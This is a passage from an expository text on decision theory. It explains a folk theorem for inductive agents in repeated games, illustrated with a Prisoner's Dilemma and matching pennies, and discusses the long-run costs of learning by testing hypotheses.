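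Two inductive agents that play the same game repeatedly, each trying only to maximise its reward in the current round, need not end up at a Nash equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, meaning a result that shows a very wide range of outcomes is possible. If a pattern of play gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed act, some pair of inductive agents will settle arbitrarily close to that pattern, even if it requires the players' acts to be correlated. Conversely, no inductive agent ends up with less on average than it could guarantee itself, as long as its hypotheses include the simplest ones.

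In Doug and Ed's Prisoner's Dilemma, extra effort guarantees at least 1. Two inductive agents can therefore learn to make a normal effort and get 2 each. Suppose Doug considers a hypothesis that recommends extra effort and promises 2.5. If he tests it while Ed is making a normal effort, he gets 3, so the promise holds and cooperation may break down. But if Ed tests extra effort in the same rounds, Doug gets only 1, and the hypothesis's record falls by 1.5 each time. Both can then have good reason to reject extra effort, although neither is punishing the other or looking ahead to later rounds.

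The theory does not require their tests to coincide. The two agents could just as well settle on taking turns to exploit each other, for an average of 1.5 each, or on a pattern that gives Doug 2.4 and Ed 1.2. In matching pennies, no single fixed act guarantees a player anything, so the theory permits a pattern in which the matcher wins 99 per cent of the time. Her opponent is rational by this standard if his tests of other strategies keep turning out badly. The theorem shows that rational agents can cooperate, but predicting whether two particular agents will requires knowing how each schedules its tests.

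### The cost of learning by testing

Both conditions concern the long run, so they don't constrain what an agent does in its first million rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this, arguing that no theory could tell an agent how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. They don't require an agent to bet sensibly on the digits of π from the start.

The wait can be extremely long. Suppose the agent regularly earns 0.6, and hypothesis number 10 could earn it 0.9. With the example allowance, this hypothesis gets 1/(100n) in round n, so it would need more than 10²⁵ rounds to accumulate the 0.6 required to compete. A larger allowance would shorten the wait but also lead to more tests of bad hypotheses.

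Those tests reduce an agent's total reward. If it tests in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and loses 0.5 each time, it loses 500 in the first million rounds. The average loss is only 0.0005 per round and keeps shrinking, but the total grows without limit. Like the embedded agents of the previous section, an inductive agent can do itself permanent damage and still count as rational in the long run.

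The theory leaves out such damage because its agent cares only about the current round. If Bob treats the two pitches as separate rounds, he likewise learns that a pitch out on the first gains him 5, without counting the 6 he loses on average from the second. He learns to hold back on the first pitch only if he treats the whole game as one round, with a single reward at the end.
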